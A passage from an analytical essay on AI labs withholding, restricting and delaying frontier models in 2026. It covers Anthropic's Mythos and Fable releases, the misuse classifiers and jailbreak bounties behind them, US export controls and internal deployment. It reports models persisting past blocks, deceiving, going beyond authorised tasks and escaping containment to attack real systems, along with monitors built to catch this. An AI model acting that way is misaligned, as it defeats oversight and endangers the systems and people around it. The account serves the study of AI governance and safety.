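Anthropic said it had been discussing the model's abilities with US officials. The government's most forceful response came two months later and concerned a model already on sale.

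### One model under two names

On 9 June, nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public as Claude Fable 5. Organisations that already had Mythos Preview received the same underlying model with different safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

Fable 5 is used with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by collecting its answers. If a classifier detects one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. It removed the restrictions on hacking for Mythos 5 and planned to do something similar for a small number of biologists.

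The two versions of this model are a very clear example of Shevlane's structured access. Fable 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at most tasks, but it served honest users in the restricted subjects less well, particularly biologists and chemists, because Anthropic sent most of their questions to the older model. Anthropic admitted that the restrictions were stricter than it would like.

Anthropic had some evidence that the safeguards worked. It had offered rewards to outsiders who could find a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model respond as if it had no safeguards, and nobody found one in more than 1,000 hours of testing. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thought it probably could not prevent universal jailbreaks altogether. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch people before they used one widely.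 To help with this, it began keeping records of all use for 30 days.

Some suspected that Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview because it lacked computing power. The June release suggests that Anthropic was short of capacity but also meant what it said about misuse. It planned to drop Fable 5 from its ordinary subscriptions after two weeks and restore it when it had enough capacity. But it could have handled a shortage by rationing the model or raising its price. A shortage alone gave it no reason to build classifiers that made the model less useful to paying customers, or to check who was asking about hacking.

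Anthropic then made vetting a regular part of its business. It kept the two names for the next version, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and described these models as the strongest at hacking of any it had released. In October it set up three levels of access for security professionals, who apply for the level that suits their work. OpenAI had begun a similar review of GPT-3's customers in 2020 and ended it within about two and a half years.

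### The government withdraws both models

Three days after the June release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. The order applied to people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). It took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

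The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the settlement as a fragile truce. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and suggested that AI companies consider whether they needed ways to check nationality.

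This bears out the forecast by Brundage and colleagues that both developers and regulators would increasingly limit access to powerful AI, as Anthropic did in April and the government did in June. The episode also supports Shevlane's point that hosted access is reversible, because Anthropic could withdraw a model already in use worldwide.

The order was crude, however. It divided people by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether someone intends to attack a computer, and in practice it also cut off the defenders for whom Anthropic had made Mythos 5. Shevlane had hoped that governments or independent bodies would set rules for access, but here a government intervened after the fact, using an export law. The earlier debate had been almost entirely about what laboratories should choose to do, and it offered little guidance on this kind of government intervention.

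### GPT-2 and Mythos Preview compared

Zvi Mowshowitz thought the two models were withheld because of different kinds of fear. He wrote that OpenAI had acted out of general precaution because it did not know what effect machine-written text would have. In *Claude Mythos*, he expected chaos if anyone with a credit card could use Mythos Preview to find unknown flaws in almost all the world's software.

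| | GPT-2 (2019) | Claude Mythos Preview (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | Misleading news, impersonation, fake or abusive posts, spam and phishing | Attacks on widely used software |
| Evidence published at first | Samples of text, test scores, a version that wrote product reviews | Counts of working exploits, examples of flaws already repaired, hashes for some others |
| Who got access | Everyone, to the smallest model; later four partner institutions, to larger ones | Eleven named partners and more than 40 other organisations |
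| Time to wider release | Almost nine months, to the full weights | Nine weeks, to hosted use of a comparable model with safeguards |
| Rivals' position | More than five groups had copied it within six months, and students published a copy | Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long; GPT-5.4 was already known for finding flaws |
| Response | Many researchers disliked the secrecy or suspected publicity | Several security experts agreed; sceptics suspected publicity or a shortage of computers; the government later restricted the successors |

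Both delays ended while the stated problem was still unsolved. OpenAI released GPT-2 without a reliable detector. When Anthropic announced Glasswing, it wrote that defending the world's software might take years, but it released Fable 5 after nine weeks. It relied on the classifiers to keep the public from using the model's most dangerous skills, instead of waiting any longer for software makers to finish their repairs. If the classifiers fail, or if a rival publishes a similar model without any, how many flaws people repaired in those weeks will matter a great deal.

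The value of the delay is also difficult to measure, because an attack prevented by repairing a flaw in May leaves no record. A researcher could estimate it roughly by counting how many of the flaws Mythos Preview reported were repaired before June, and how many of the repaired flaws other models later found. Attackers would probably have discovered the flaws in that second group.

### Withheld from the public, in use at the company

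Anthropic staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely on 24 February, six weeks before the official announcement. In a risk report, Anthropic wrote that employees used it heavily for programming, generating data and tasks that it carried out largely by itself. A decision about public release does not affect internal deployment of this kind.

Before using the model internally, Anthropic for the first time set aside 24 hours to check whether a model was likely to damage the company's own systems. Bostrom had imagined a careful developer isolating a very capable system and studying it before letting it act. Anthropic's check had a similar purpose, but it lasted one day, and the company then used the model on its real code.

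Internal deployment can make a race worse, because a company's researchers may use the withheld model to build the next one, an advantage that competitors without access don't get. Anthropic's staff had a Mythos model for 15 weeks before the public did. If it made their research 10% faster, they made an extra week and a half of progress in that time. If it made their research twice as fast, which is the threshold in Anthropic's policy, they would have made an extra 15 weeks of progress.

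A withheld model can therefore extend a careful developer's lead, whereas Alexander and Bostrom had expected secrecy only to preserve it. But a company that uses its best model to build a better one spends at least some of the extra time on something other than safety. The public also has less chance to object to a model it cannot see. Understanding AI raised the possibility that companies would routinely keep their best models for themselves.

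OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of an internal deployment that went wrong. The model was designed to work independently for very long periods and had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. When OpenAI let a limited group of staff use it under supervision, it began doing unwanted things that earlier tests had not revealed. It often kept trying when something blocked it, whereas previous models usually gave up.

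OpenAI stopped internal use of the model and turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, because forgetting them had been one cause of the failures. It also built a monitor that follows a whole task and can interrupt it, since steps that each look acceptable can together lead to something no one would have approved. When OpenAI repeated some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, the monitor caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything the monitor missed to be minor. The company then restored limited access. By July it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in several weeks.

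OpenAI saw this as confirming the value of iterative deployment, which it was now practising with its own employees. Its argument is reasonable, since supervised use caught these failures after every set of tests had missed them. But the method depends on the first failures being tolerable, as they were here. Bostrom's warning about the treacherous turn also still applies, because a model that behaves well for several weeks under a monitor may have improved or may be behaving well because it is monitored.

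The same account gives a small example of a withheld model advancing AI research. During an internal test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better way to shrink the weight updates towards the end of training. Once the method was public, other contestants used it in several record-breaking entries, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

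### From withholding models to delaying them

In September OpenAI also shelved a model it had intended to sell, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had been due for release in October but fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the problems included deception and a tendency to go beyond authorised tasks. OpenAI was worried about the model's own behaviour, whereas the developers of GPT-2 and Mythos Preview had worried about what people would do with those models. The concern about Astra is much closer to what most of the safety community had feared before 2019.

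That same month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation. The second was a run of incidents, at Anthropic and elsewhere, in which models escaped the environments meant to contain them and some attacked real systems.

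Amodei thought the 2023 proposal for a six-month pause made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one might fail. By 2026, he believed that an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom had also supposed in 2016 that some safety work has to come late. If they are right, a delay helps safety most near the end of a race, when a company also has the most to lose by delaying.

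On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for a law and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. The company had made four separate decisions about its models:

- It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers for misuse improved.
- It had delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
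- It had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to protect the weights better and improve alignment.
- It would wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on making models more capable.

Some of the coverage confused the pause in releases with the delay in training. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treated the six weeks as a delay to the release of an existing model, although the article also quotes Amodei describing the pause in releases separately. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, correctly reported that the six weeks applied to training. The distinction matters because a pause in releases protects the public from misuse without slowing a race, while a delay in training slows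 at least one company. Few developers had publicly delayed training like this before.

The 14-day wait is the first of these measures aimed directly at internal deployment, but it is short. Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so if the new one would make their work 20% faster, they would lose less than three days of progress. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) noted that Amodei wanted a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. With the same 20% speedup, the researchers would lose 12 to 18 days of progress.

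Amodei's explanation of the six-week delay suggests why Anthropic did not adopt the longer wait alone. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. This is Bostrom's argument about leads. Still, Anthropic gave up some time voluntarily and hoped that others would follow, so a race can leave room for more caution than Alexander's story of Dr Good and Dr Amoral might suggest. For longer delays, Amodei looked to legislation and to agreements between companies, some of which would need the government's help to be legal.

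Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because rumours had spread over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and either the announcement or the rumours could have moved the price.

Much of the safety community was less impressed. Days before Anthropic's stock-market debut in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI laboratory. On the day of the debut, more than 100 people gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Amodei argues that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by competing at the frontier, but he concedes that being in front also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers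 this a bad trade-off. He argues that other companies may copy Anthropic's safety practices, but they also copy its race towards superintelligence, for which he considers those practices woefully inadequate.

Anthropic has at least made its promises easier to check by giving outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, roughly the access an employee has. Until recently, nobody outside Anthropic could have confirmed that its researchers were waiting 14 days, just as nobody outside OpenAI could have confirmed in 2019 what the company knew about GPT-2. Amodei wants such evaluators to verify that companies keep their commitments, to report incidents and to help assess how models are trained, but he did not propose giving them the power to stop a release.
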